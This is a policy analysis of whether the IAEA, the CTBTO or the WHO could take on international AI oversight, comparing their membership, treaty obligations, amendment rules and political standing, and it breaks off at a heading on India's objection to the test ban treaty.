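# Could the IAEA, the CTBTO or the WHO Host International AI Oversight? Membership Gaps and Political Standing

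## Three organizations and the AI tasks proposed for them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) are intergovernmental organizations that states set up by treaty, fund and control. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions, and the WHO coordinates work against disease. Since 2023, advocates of international oversight of advanced artificial intelligence have pointed to such bodies, especially the IAEA, sometimes as models for a new agency and sometimes as candidates to do the work themselves.

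A host, in this report, is an existing organization that takes on an AI task. Any host might lack the necessary skills. Nuclear inspectors, for example, might not understand what they see in a data center. A host might also lack standing, which depends on whether the states that build advanced AI are members, would accept its decisions and would keep funding it. Standing matters first, because governments decide whether to admit inspectors.

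### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A government that signs a treaty states that it intends to join and takes on a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It accepts the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, which usually requires domestic approval (in the United States, by two thirds of the Senate). Those obligations take effect once the treaty enters into force, and each treaty sets its own threshold for that.

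The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature in July 1968. It could take effect only after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other signatories had ratified it, which happened in March 1970. During those twenty months, the treaty did not yet require early signatories to admit inspections. The test ban treaty has a much harder threshold to meet, because all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it, and some have not.

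### What each body is and what it can require

| | IAEA | CTBTO | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | Statute in force July 1957 | Treaty open for signature September 1996; Preparatory Commission since November 1996 | Constitution in force April 1948 |
| Headquarters | Vienna | Vienna | Geneva |
| Where all members meet | General Conference | Preparatory Commission | World Health Assembly |
| Smaller governing organ | Board of Governors, 35 states | None yet; the treaty provides for an Executive Council of 51 states | Executive Board, 34 health experts whom member states designate |
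| Head of staff | Director General | Executive Secretary | Director-General |

Fear of nuclear war was one of the main reasons for founding the IAEA, according to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). States accept the agency's safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA can require of a state only what that state has agreed to. The NPT obliges its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and admit inspectors. The Additional Protocol, which states may decline, gives inspectors wider access. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes have voluntary offer agreements instead of comprehensive ones, and they choose which civilian sites the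 IAEA may inspect.

This leaves considerable room for bargaining. Murphy (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include the Additional Protocol, although the IAEA's head said that something close to it on some points was in preparation. If a state breaks its agreement, the Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, but any sanctions have to come from the Council.

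The CTBTO has less power over its members, because its treaty is not in force and a provisional body, the Preparatory Commission, does its work. That work is still substantial. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the International Monitoring System has over 330 facilities and the organization has 187 member states, a figure that counts signatories. The stations detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive traces in the air. States host them by agreement and receive the data. The CTBTO will have no right to send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

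The WHO has no inspectorate. Its strongest legal tool for emergencies is the International Health Regulations, which oblige a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. The WHO cannot enter a country uninvited to check for such events, and it cannot penalize a state that fails to report one. The World Health Assembly has the unusual power to adopt regulations on a short list of health subjects that bind every member that does not object in time. The United States has left the WHO, so these regulations no longer bind it as a member.

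### The four AI tasks

Proposals for international AI oversight involve four kinds of work, and an organization suited to one may be bad at another.

Verifying limits on AI development is the most demanding of the proposed tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Verifiers would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for, and the agreement would also prohibit some lines of research. For such checks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For AI, checking correctness means confirming that a declared data center holds the chips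 and runs the work that its owner reported. Checking completeness is harder because it means ruling out undeclared data centers.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. For example, the IAEA requires an itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart is a confidential report in which developers or data center operators list their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates this as conceptually sound but of low feasibility for now, because nobody has the authority to demand the list.

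A monitoring network would collect evidence continuously instead of waiting for states to declare their activities. The obvious comparison is the CTBTO's network of stations. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recounts an episode from 1988 in which the United States and the Soviet Union, while still competing in weapons, jointly tested seismic methods for verifying an earlier treaty on nuclear tests, which is an encouraging precedent. But a training run sends out no signal like the seismic waves from an explosion, which can be detected without the responsible government's cooperation, so a network for AI would have to rely on indirect evidence. Krawec proposes a public version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that collects news reports, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Krawec gives the proposal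 a high feasibility rating because it needs no state's consent, but independent researchers could run it for the same reason, so it may not need an international host.

Some outside groups already do something close to this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by a research group that tracks AI trends, includes estimates of national chip holdings based on customs and production data. It estimates that the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, which gives a fair idea of how much outsiders can learn without inspection rights.

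The WHO looks most like a precedent on incident alerts, because of its 24-hour rule. The IAEA also has a precedent in this area, a convention adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl accident that requires states to give early notification of nuclear accidents with effects across borders. Krawec suggests that AI developers could voluntarily report incidents and known cases of misuse, much as some states send the IAEA more trade data than they are required to. Krawec rates the feasibility of this as medium because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

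The remaining task is scientific assessment and standard-setting. The WHO already issues health guidance, and the IAEA already writes safety standards for nuclear technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out four institutional models from earlier work. An assessment body would resemble the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, while a body for standards and monitoring would resemble the IAEA or the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The other two are a scheme for sharing access to the technology, like the vaccine alliance Gavi, and a joint research laboratory like CERN. Sharing benefits and running laboratories are not strictly oversight, but a laboratory with exclusive rights to advanced AI research would need verification. An article in Lawfare points out that a ban on such research outside one international facility would require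 a way to detect unauthorized projects elsewhere.

### Using the IAEA and copying it

"An IAEA for AI" can mean giving an AI task to the existing IAEA, with its present members, Board and statute. It can also mean founding a new agency that resembles it. People easily confuse the two, but nearly all the prominent proposals are for a new agency.

The phrase "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" dates from spring 2023, when OpenAI's cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Around the same time, The Elders, a group of former political leaders then chaired by Mary Robinson, called for global cooperation on AI and warned against letting the industry regulate itself.

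The more recent proposals follow the same pattern. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a new body of the IAEA type. It describes the closest existing proposal as an International AI Organisation modelled on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again suggested an organization "similar to" the IAEA (Arab News, *OpenAI’s Altman says world ‘urgently’ needs AI regulation*, 2026). *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety testing, without licensing every model.

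Robinson returned to the subject in TIME in September 2026 with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. The IAEA and the WHO work in those two fields, but the precedents alone do not establish whether to use the existing bodies or create new ones modelled on them.

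The IAEA's safeguards department already uses AI to analyze data for nuclear inspections, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. The document cites a mandate to take account of technological developments in nuclear safeguards. Overseeing AI developers would be a different mandate.

A new agency modeled on an existing one would need a new treaty, which takes time to sign and ratify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build, while AI is moving much faster. An existing agency that hosted AI oversight would have offices, staff and members from the start. It would also have existing disputes among its members, and those with no stake in advanced AI would have a say in the new work. A new agency could begin with the few states that matter and write its rules around them.

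Much of the criticism of the nuclear analogy applies to either route. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports two common objections, that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules and that no event has produced agreement on AI risk as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* replies that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. Perhaps so, but states can agree on a danger and still refuse to admit inspectors.

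*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a different objection, that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count. This objection is strong against a body that would judge what models can do, but weaker against one that would track chips, which are physical objects. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

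The IAEA's enforcement record can support opposite conclusions. In 2023 Chatham House, though skeptical of the nuclear model for AI, called the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. It credited the agency with helping to reverse most of the violations it found, though not North Korea's, and counted Iran as a success "thus far". Two years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Brundage draws the narrower lesson that having an inspection agency does not by itself settle what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules. The same limit would apply to any organization that hosted AI inspections.

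The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", in which several institutions each handle part of AI oversight, rather than a single agency. If that is right, the useful question is which body could host which task, and the WHO and CTBTO are worth considering alongside the IAEA.

### Who the AI powers are

The AI powers are the states whose companies, chips or computing capacity matter most to advanced AI. They are usually measured by compute, the computing capacity developers use to train and run AI systems. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is growing, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch's figure for the United States in the first half of 2026 as 78%. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of them are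 weaker models.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so an agreement without the United States would miss most of what there is to inspect. China's case for second place rests on its share of compute, its leading AI developers and its domestic chip maker, Huawei, whose output no foreign government licenses. But measured in compute, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and would fall perhaps to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

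A second group of states controls steps in making chips, including the production of this memory. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korean firms make most of the advanced memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and Japan provides essential materials and equipment.

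Market shares are an uncertain guide to how much control these positions give a government. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record company headquarters separately from production locations. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. Both can matter for an inspection agreement, since one government may have authority over the firm and another over the building.

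### Six questions for judging a host

1. Are the needed states members? A long membership list can mislead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts 178 IAEA members against 193 in the UN, but for AI the absence of one chip-making state could outweigh the presence of a hundred others.

2. Are they bound? A member may have signed without ratifying, or may have accepted only the lighter obligations on offer. For the new task there would be no obligations at all until states agreed to some.

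3. Can they leave? The NPT allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its departure in 2003. An exit right that a state can use just as a violation comes to light weakens every other promise.

4. Does the governing organ decide on evidence? Politicization means deciding a question by political alignment when the rules call for a technical judgment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that the legitimacy of verification weakens when its results enter a process that great powers dominate. Voting rules matter here too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that works by consensus, in which other states accuse Russia of single-handedly blocking updates to the control lists.

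5. Do members pay? Assessed contributions are dues that a member owes under an agreed scale. Voluntary gifts come on top, and the giver can attach conditions or stop. An organization can have a sound mandate on paper and still lack the cash to carry it out.

6. Have the AI powers said they would consent? The people behind the best-known proposals are company founders, scholars, a UN Secretary-General and former heads of state and international organizations. None of them can ratify a treaty for Washington or Beijing.

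## Which AI powers are members, what binds them and who could block a new task

Eleven of the twelve governments compared below belong to the IAEA. Taiwan does not, but it admits the agency's inspectors. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) lists 182 members as of 24 November 2026. The newest is Timor-Leste, which won admission in September, according to Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica e à Convenção sobre Munições* (2026).

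Of the three bodies, only the IAEA currently carries out inspections, so the third column covers all the inspections each government is subject to from them. The Board seats are for 2025–26 (IAEA, 2025). The other columns describe December 2026.

| | IAEA Board seat | What IAEA inspectors may check | Test ban treaty | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Civilian sites it offers | Signed, not ratified | Left in January 2026 |
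| China | Yes | Civilian sites it offers | Signed, not ratified | Member |
| Russia | Yes | Civilian sites it offers | Signed; withdrew its ratification in 2023 | Member |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Civilian sites it offers | Ratified | Member |
| France | Yes | Civilian sites it offers | Ratified | Member |
| India | Yes | Sites India has listed as civilian | Not signed | Member |
| Israel | No | Particular sites only | Signed, not ratified | Member |
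| Japan | Yes | All nuclear material | Ratified | Member |
| South Korea | No | All nuclear material | Ratified | Member |
| Netherlands | Yes | All nuclear material | Ratified | Member |
| United Arab Emirates | No | All nuclear material | Ratified | Member |
| Taiwan | Not a member | All nuclear material, although it is not a member | Cannot sign | Not a member; observer 2009–2016 |

The United Arab Emirates and the United States are both IAEA members, but their positions have little else in common. The UAE has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and in a 2009 agreement with the United States it also gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It had no Board seat in 2025–26. The United States has a Board seat every year and decides which of its own sites are open to inspection.

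Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UAE have accepted nearly everything the three bodies ask. They matter to AI mostly as suppliers of chip technology or buyers of chips. The two leading developers of AI have accepted much less. Neither has ratified the test ban treaty, and each chooses what inspectors can see.

### Inspection by invitation

The NPT does not oblige its five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, to admit inspectors. They do so under voluntary offer agreements. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other industrial states objected that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open civilian plants in the United States to the IAEA, and the other four nuclear-weapon states eventually made their own offers.

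Under such an agreement, the state gives the agency a list of civilian facilities and omits any it considers important to national security. The agency picks only a few sites from the list, because it prefers to use its inspectors where a diversion would break a treaty. The state can later take a site off the list or remove material from a site. Inspectors can conclude only that the material at the chosen sites stayed in peaceful use or left by the agreed procedure. They learn nothing about the state's weapons work, which the NPT does not forbid.

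All five also have an Additional Protocol in force, but their protocols are weaker than those Japan and the Netherlands accepted. The American protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, and China's mostly concerns its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they have no comprehensive safeguards agreements. IAEA inspectors check only particular facilities there, usually because a foreign supplier insisted on it. In Israel they visit a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which outsiders believe produced the plutonium for Israel's weapons. In Pakistan they visit power reactors that Canada and China supplied but not the reactors that make plutonium for bombs. India drew up its own list of civilian reactors for inspection as part of a nuclear deal with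 the United States.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of that work was in states without nuclear weapons. The agency's inspectors have a great deal of experience, but they gained it mainly in countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and only a small part of it in the United States or China.

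### What this inequality implies for AI

An agreement to limit AI training would have to work the other way round, because its main subjects would be the United States and China. A regime built on voluntary offers would monitor Dutch data centers closely but inspect only the American ones that Washington offered. If each government chose which data centers to show, inspectors could confirm that the declarations for those buildings were correct, but not that the government had declared every data center. They could therefore miss a hidden data center, the violation that each side would most fear from the other.

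Great powers have sometimes accepted stricter terms. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and kept a permanent watch at a missile plant in each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, so its inspectors visit chemical plants in the United States, China and Russia as well as in smaller states. But the American implementing law allows the president to refuse an inspection at short notice on national security grounds. Under both treaties, the powerful states accepted the same prohibition as every other party, which the nuclear-weapon states have not done under the NPT.

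The IAEA once came close to such a role. From 1996 to 2002 it worked with the United States and Russia on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to check plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programs. They developed equipment that could confirm what a container held without revealing the design of a warhead. They also drafted a model legal agreement, but neither government ever put material under it. AI developers would also want to keep secrets from inspectors, in their case model weights and code, and the initiative's outcome suggests that solving the confidentiality problem is not enough to get two rivals to sign.

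The other members would also have to tolerate any special treatment, and many already resent how they are treated. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition based on the agency's archives, traces the complaint back to the drafting of the Statute. In 1956 India's delegate warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Since 2015 Iran has used the General Conference to attack what it calls the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". The description is fair, although Iran has its own reasons for disliking the Board. The United States itself spoke of "11 de facto permanent members" in the debates of 1969.

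Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates for the next Board the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight world areas that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22. So a Board that took on AI would include Australia and South Africa for their standing in nuclear technology, while South Korea, which makes most of the world's advanced memory chips, would have to win an election. *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, lists the eleven states that the Conference elected in September 2026, and South Korea is not among them. Changing the criterion would require amending the Statute, and the last attempt to change the Board's composition has been stalled since 1999.

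### Taiwan

Taiwan poses the hardest membership problem for all three bodies, because it belongs to none of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. An agreement that tracked AI chips from the factory onward would have to start in Taiwan.

The government in Taipei, as the Republic of China, was an early member of the IAEA and the WHO. In October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognized the government in Beijing as China's only representative. The IAEA's Board did the same in December, and the World Health Assembly followed in May 1972. Beijing did not join the IAEA until 1984, so the agency had no Chinese member for twelve years.

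Inspections in Taiwan continued after its IAEA membership ended. Under Article III of the Statute, governments that have made a nuclear deal with each other can ask the agency to safeguard it, even if they are not members. The United States had supplied Taiwan with nuclear material and equipment on condition that Taiwan use them peacefully. A December 1971 agreement between Washington, Taipei and the IAEA (INFCIRC/158) made the agency responsible for checking this, and that agreement stayed in force. Taiwan had also ratified the NPT in 1970 and still considers itself bound by it. The agency now applies safeguards to all nuclear material on the island and describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. An IAEA report on safeguards in 2025 counts states with agreements in the main text and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote.

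The arrangement works in practice, and it gives Taiwan most of the duties of a member but no vote. A log in *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, records 68 person-days of work by inspectors and technicians in the first half of 2025. They took inventories at the power stations, made some unannounced visits and checked the design of a research reactor that Taiwan shut in 1988, when the United States discovered that Taiwan was working toward a bomb. According to the commission's *IAEA*, the regulator has kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's office in Austria since 1995 to deal with the agency.

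A similar three-way agreement to put inspectors in chip factories would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state, but the IAEA could not use it for chips because Article III covers only nuclear activities. The politics would also differ. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and protection, and Washington used that leverage against Taiwan's weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988. With chips, each side depends on the other, since American companies cannot yet get their best processors made in quantity anywhere else. Beijing has good reason to tolerate inspectors who make sure that Taiwan has no bomb. It might also like inspectors to count TSMC's output, but it would probably object to any document that Taipei signed as an equal party.

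Taiwan's place at the WHO has depended on Beijing's goodwill. Taiwan began asking for observer status at the World Health Assembly in 1997 and failed every year for more than a decade, including after SARS hit the island badly in 2003. In 2005 the WHO's secretariat and Beijing signed a memorandum that put contacts with Taiwanese experts under Chinese control. In 2008 Taiwan elected Ma Ying-jeou, who wanted closer relations with the mainland. The WHO's Director-General invited Taiwan to observe under the name "Chinese Taipei" in 2009 and repeated the invitation each year through 2016.

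The Director-General invited Taiwan with Beijing's agreement, and the Assembly never voted on the invitation. The last one arrived late, after Tsai Ing-wen had won the presidency, and cited the UN's 1971 resolution. Tsai would not endorse Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China, and no invitation came in 2017. Taiwan lost its place because of how its citizens had voted, not because of any change in its health system. The Assembly has repeatedly declined to take up proposals from Taiwan's allies to restore the invitation.

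Taiwan has no standing at the CTBTO. Only states can sign the test ban treaty, and the UN Secretary-General, who receives the signatures, follows the 1971 resolution.

### The votes needed to change the founding texts

The IAEA's Statute limits the agency to atomic energy, the WHO's Constitution limits that organization to health, and the test ban treaty limits the CTBTO to nuclear explosions. Giving any of them a general power to inspect AI development would therefore require amending its founding text.

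| | IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | WHO Constitution, Article 73 | Test ban treaty, Article VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | 90 days' notice to members | Six months' notice to members | Treaty must be in force, and a majority of parties must support holding a conference |
| Vote | Two thirds of those voting in the General Conference | Two thirds of those voting in the World Health Assembly | A majority of all parties, with none against |
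| Acceptance at home | Two thirds of members: 122 of 182 | Two thirds of members: 129 of 193 | Every state that voted in favor |
| How many can block by not accepting | 61 | 65 | 1 |

The WHO had 194 members before the United States left. Argentina has also announced its departure, which would bring the total to 192 and the amendment threshold to 128. The legal effect of these exits is debatable, but whether the WHO has 192, 193 or 194 members, 65 can block an amendment by never accepting it.

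Those 65 could block an amendment without voting against it. A government can support an amendment in Geneva or Vienna and then never send it to its parliament, which has the same effect as a refusal. Even so, six sets of amendments to the WHO's Constitution have taken effect, mostly to enlarge the Executive Board. The first, adopted in 1959, took less than a year and a half, and the later ones took between about four and eight years each. But a 1965 amendment that would have let the Assembly suspend members that practice racial discrimination has never reached the threshold.

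The United States and China each count as one member at the IAEA and the WHO, and neither can veto an amendment. A change to the IAEA's Statute comes into force for all members, including those that opposed it, once two thirds have accepted it. In principle, 122 governments could therefore add AI to the agency's mandate even if both countries objected. Article XVIII allows a member that will not accept an amendment to withdraw by written notice. The agency would also still need each state's agreement before it could inspect there, so the majority could create an inspectorate but could not make the two most important countries admit it.

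The test ban treaty cannot be amended under Article VII until it is in force, which requires ratification by all the states on its Annex 2 list. As of late 2025, 178 states had ratified and nine on the list had not, so the treaty would have at least 187 parties when it entered into force. An amendment would then need at least 94 votes in favor and none against. The nine include the United States, China, Russia, India, Iran and North Korea, each of which would gain a veto over new tasks by ratifying. Small technical changes to the treaty's protocol can pass more easily, but a network for monitoring AI would not qualify.

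### The IAEA amendment of 1999

On 1 October 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the amendment is still not in force. The Conference's president said its approval had resolved a "long-standing problem". The amendment would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25.

Earlier changes took effect faster. By Mayhew's account, the Conference adopted the first enlargement of the Board in 1961, and it took effect in February 1963. The second enlargement took from 1970 to 1973, and a change that made room for China took from 1984 to 1990. Membership grew throughout, so more and more parliaments and ministries had to act.

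By June 2025, 68 members had accepted the 1999 amendment, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). Niger and Senegal have done so since, going by the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, which makes 70. The dates of acceptance tell the story. By the end of 2005, 42 members had accepted, and only 28 more did so in the following twenty years. Meanwhile each new member of the agency raised the target:

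| | Acceptances | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 47 | 96 | 49 |
| Late 2026 | 70 | 122 | 52 |

Although 23 more states had accepted the amendment, the number still needed for it to take effect had risen by three. At the average pace since 2005, the remaining 52 acceptances would take until the 2060s, assuming no more states join the agency.

The AI powers are split over the amendment. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain, France and Israel have accepted it, but the United States, China, Russia, India and the UAE were not among the 70 states that had. American diplomats have still defended it in debate as "the appropriate process" for changing the Board. The United States gives up nothing by supporting a reform it has not ratified, and the present Board stays as it is. South Korea, which had accepted the amendment within five months, complained in 2005 that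 states "should not conduct themselves indefinitely as though there were no agreement".

Even with 122 acceptances, the amendment could not take effect without a list that assigns every member to one of the eight areas. Both the Board and the General Conference must approve the list by 90% of those voting. If everyone voted, four states could block it on the Board and 19 in the Conference. The Arab League has 21 members in the agency, enough to block the list in the Conference, and the dispute behind this condition was over Israel. In 1998 the Arab Group wrote that it could accept any solution that did not put Israel in the area of the Middle East and South Asia before there was peace in the region.

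Nobody has adopted such a list. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft existed, some replied that its existence would be too sensitive, and others said there were several. Meanwhile, a state that no area group will admit cannot stand for election to the Board. Mayhew counts 12 such states as of September 2026. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, told the Conference in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years.

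Amendments can stall even without a dispute like the one over seats and Israel. The same Conference in 1999 approved a second amendment, which would let the agency budget for two years at a time. It involves no territorial dispute, yet it is not in force either, so ordinary inertia seems to explain much of the delay. An AI amendment might be more urgent, but it would have far more opponents than a budget change and, like the amendment on seats, would raise the question of who sits on the Board.

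### What an ordinary decision could add

A host can take on some work without an amendment if the work fits its existing mandate. The IAEA could write safety standards for AI systems in reactor control rooms, or collect information on their use in nuclear science. If an AI failure caused a nuclear accident that affected other countries, the 1986 convention on early notification would already apply. Governments negotiated that convention within months of the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect that October, which shows how quickly they can adopt a new duty when it fits the agency's field and they all want it. But if a data center had its own reactor, the IAEA's mandate would cover only the reactor.

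The WHO could take on two kinds of AI task. It already issues guidance on the use of AI in medicine, and the Assembly could ask for more by simple majority. The duty to notify under the International Health Regulations would also cover an outbreak engineered with the help of AI, because the Regulations apply to disease whatever its origin. That duty would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control or stole money. The test ban organization's Preparatory Commission exists to get the treaty's verification system ready, and using the system's stations for a new purpose is easier to justify than building a different network.

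If a host interpreted its mandate generously to take on an AI task, a member that opposed the task could argue that it was outside the host's field. In 1993 the WHO's Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the use of nuclear weapons would be lawful given its effects on health. The Court declined to answer in 1996, by eleven votes to three, holding that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons but that their legality was outside its field. Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute sends unsettled disputes over the Statute's meaning to the same Court.

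The NPT, a separate treaty, gave the IAEA its largest job in 1968 without changing the Statute. That worked because Article III already allowed the agency to apply safeguards to a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if the state asked. The Statute has no similar clause for AI, so if the United States and China signed an AI treaty naming the IAEA as inspector, the agency would have no basis for accepting. If all its members wanted the arrangement, they could probably find wording that allowed it, but a single objection would make that difficult.

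Even a task within the mandate needs votes and money. Most decisions of the IAEA's Board require a simple majority of those voting, or 18 if all 35 members vote for or against, so no single power can block them. In June 2026 the Board passed a resolution on Iran by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, although Russia and China voted against it, according to Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026). But the amount of the budget needs a two-thirds majority, which 12 of the 35 can block. If the ten abstainers had joined the three opponents in a budget vote, they would have blocked it. The General Conference must also approve the budget by two thirds, and 61 members can block it there. Many of the agency's members joined for help with nuclear medicine, agriculture or power, and they would want to know which of these programs would lose money to AI.

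The state under inspection has other ways to obstruct. The agency must consult it before designating inspectors for its territory, and the Statute entitles the state to have its officials accompany the inspectors, as long as they don't delay them. Under a voluntary offer, the state could leave the data center off the list of facilities open to inspection.

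## Why the test ban treaty has never entered into force

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it, so any one of them can block it. By December 2026, 179 states had ratified, including 35 of the 44. The treaty is still not in force after thirty years because it lacks ratification by the other nine, which include the United States, China and Russia.

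### How 44 states came to hold a veto

Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has deposited its ratification with the UN Secretary-General, and a majority of states cannot waive this requirement. The states that have ratified may hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, and they have done so about every two years since 1999. But they can act only by consensus and within international law, so in practice the conferences just urge the remaining Annex 2 states to ratify.

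According to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), Annex 2 lists the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, belonged to it on 18 June 1996, and appeared in the IAEA's published lists of countries with power or research reactors. The Conference is the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms treaties by consensus. Because the criteria do not mention weapons, the list includes Bangladesh, Peru and Zaire, though none of them was expected to build a nuclear bomb.

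*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history by a campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, identifies the eight states the negotiators really had in mind as the five recognized nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Britain, Russia and China insisted that all eight had to join before the treaty took effect. In March 1996 the British delegation informally suggested a formula covering only those eight, and almost everyone disliked it. Egypt and other Arab states would not accept wording that seemed to recognize Israel as a nuclear power. Israel had never admitted to having the bomb and did not want a treaty to imply that it did. Japan and South Africa worried about blurring the NPT's line between states with and without nuclear weapons. A longer list based on reactors included the same eight without singling them out, but it also gave 36 other states a veto over the treaty's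 entry into force.

Most delegations had wanted a looser rule for entry into force, but they left the matter until late because it had been easy to settle in earlier treaties. The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed requiring ratification by 37 states that would host important monitoring stations. On 20 June 1996 he suggested a more flexible scheme that would let the treaty take effect after five years with 75 ratifications, but Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected it. The list of 44 states appeared on 28 June. At about the same time, after President Clinton had spoken to Prime Minister John Major at a summit in Lyon, the British government told its ambassador to be more flexible. By then the text was already before the delegations, and the US government decided that reopening it was too risky.

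Britain reasoned that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated, but Pakistan has never signed. Johnson also recounts that the American analyst George Perkovich warned in early June 1996 that making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating" if India was unlikely to join.

### India's objection

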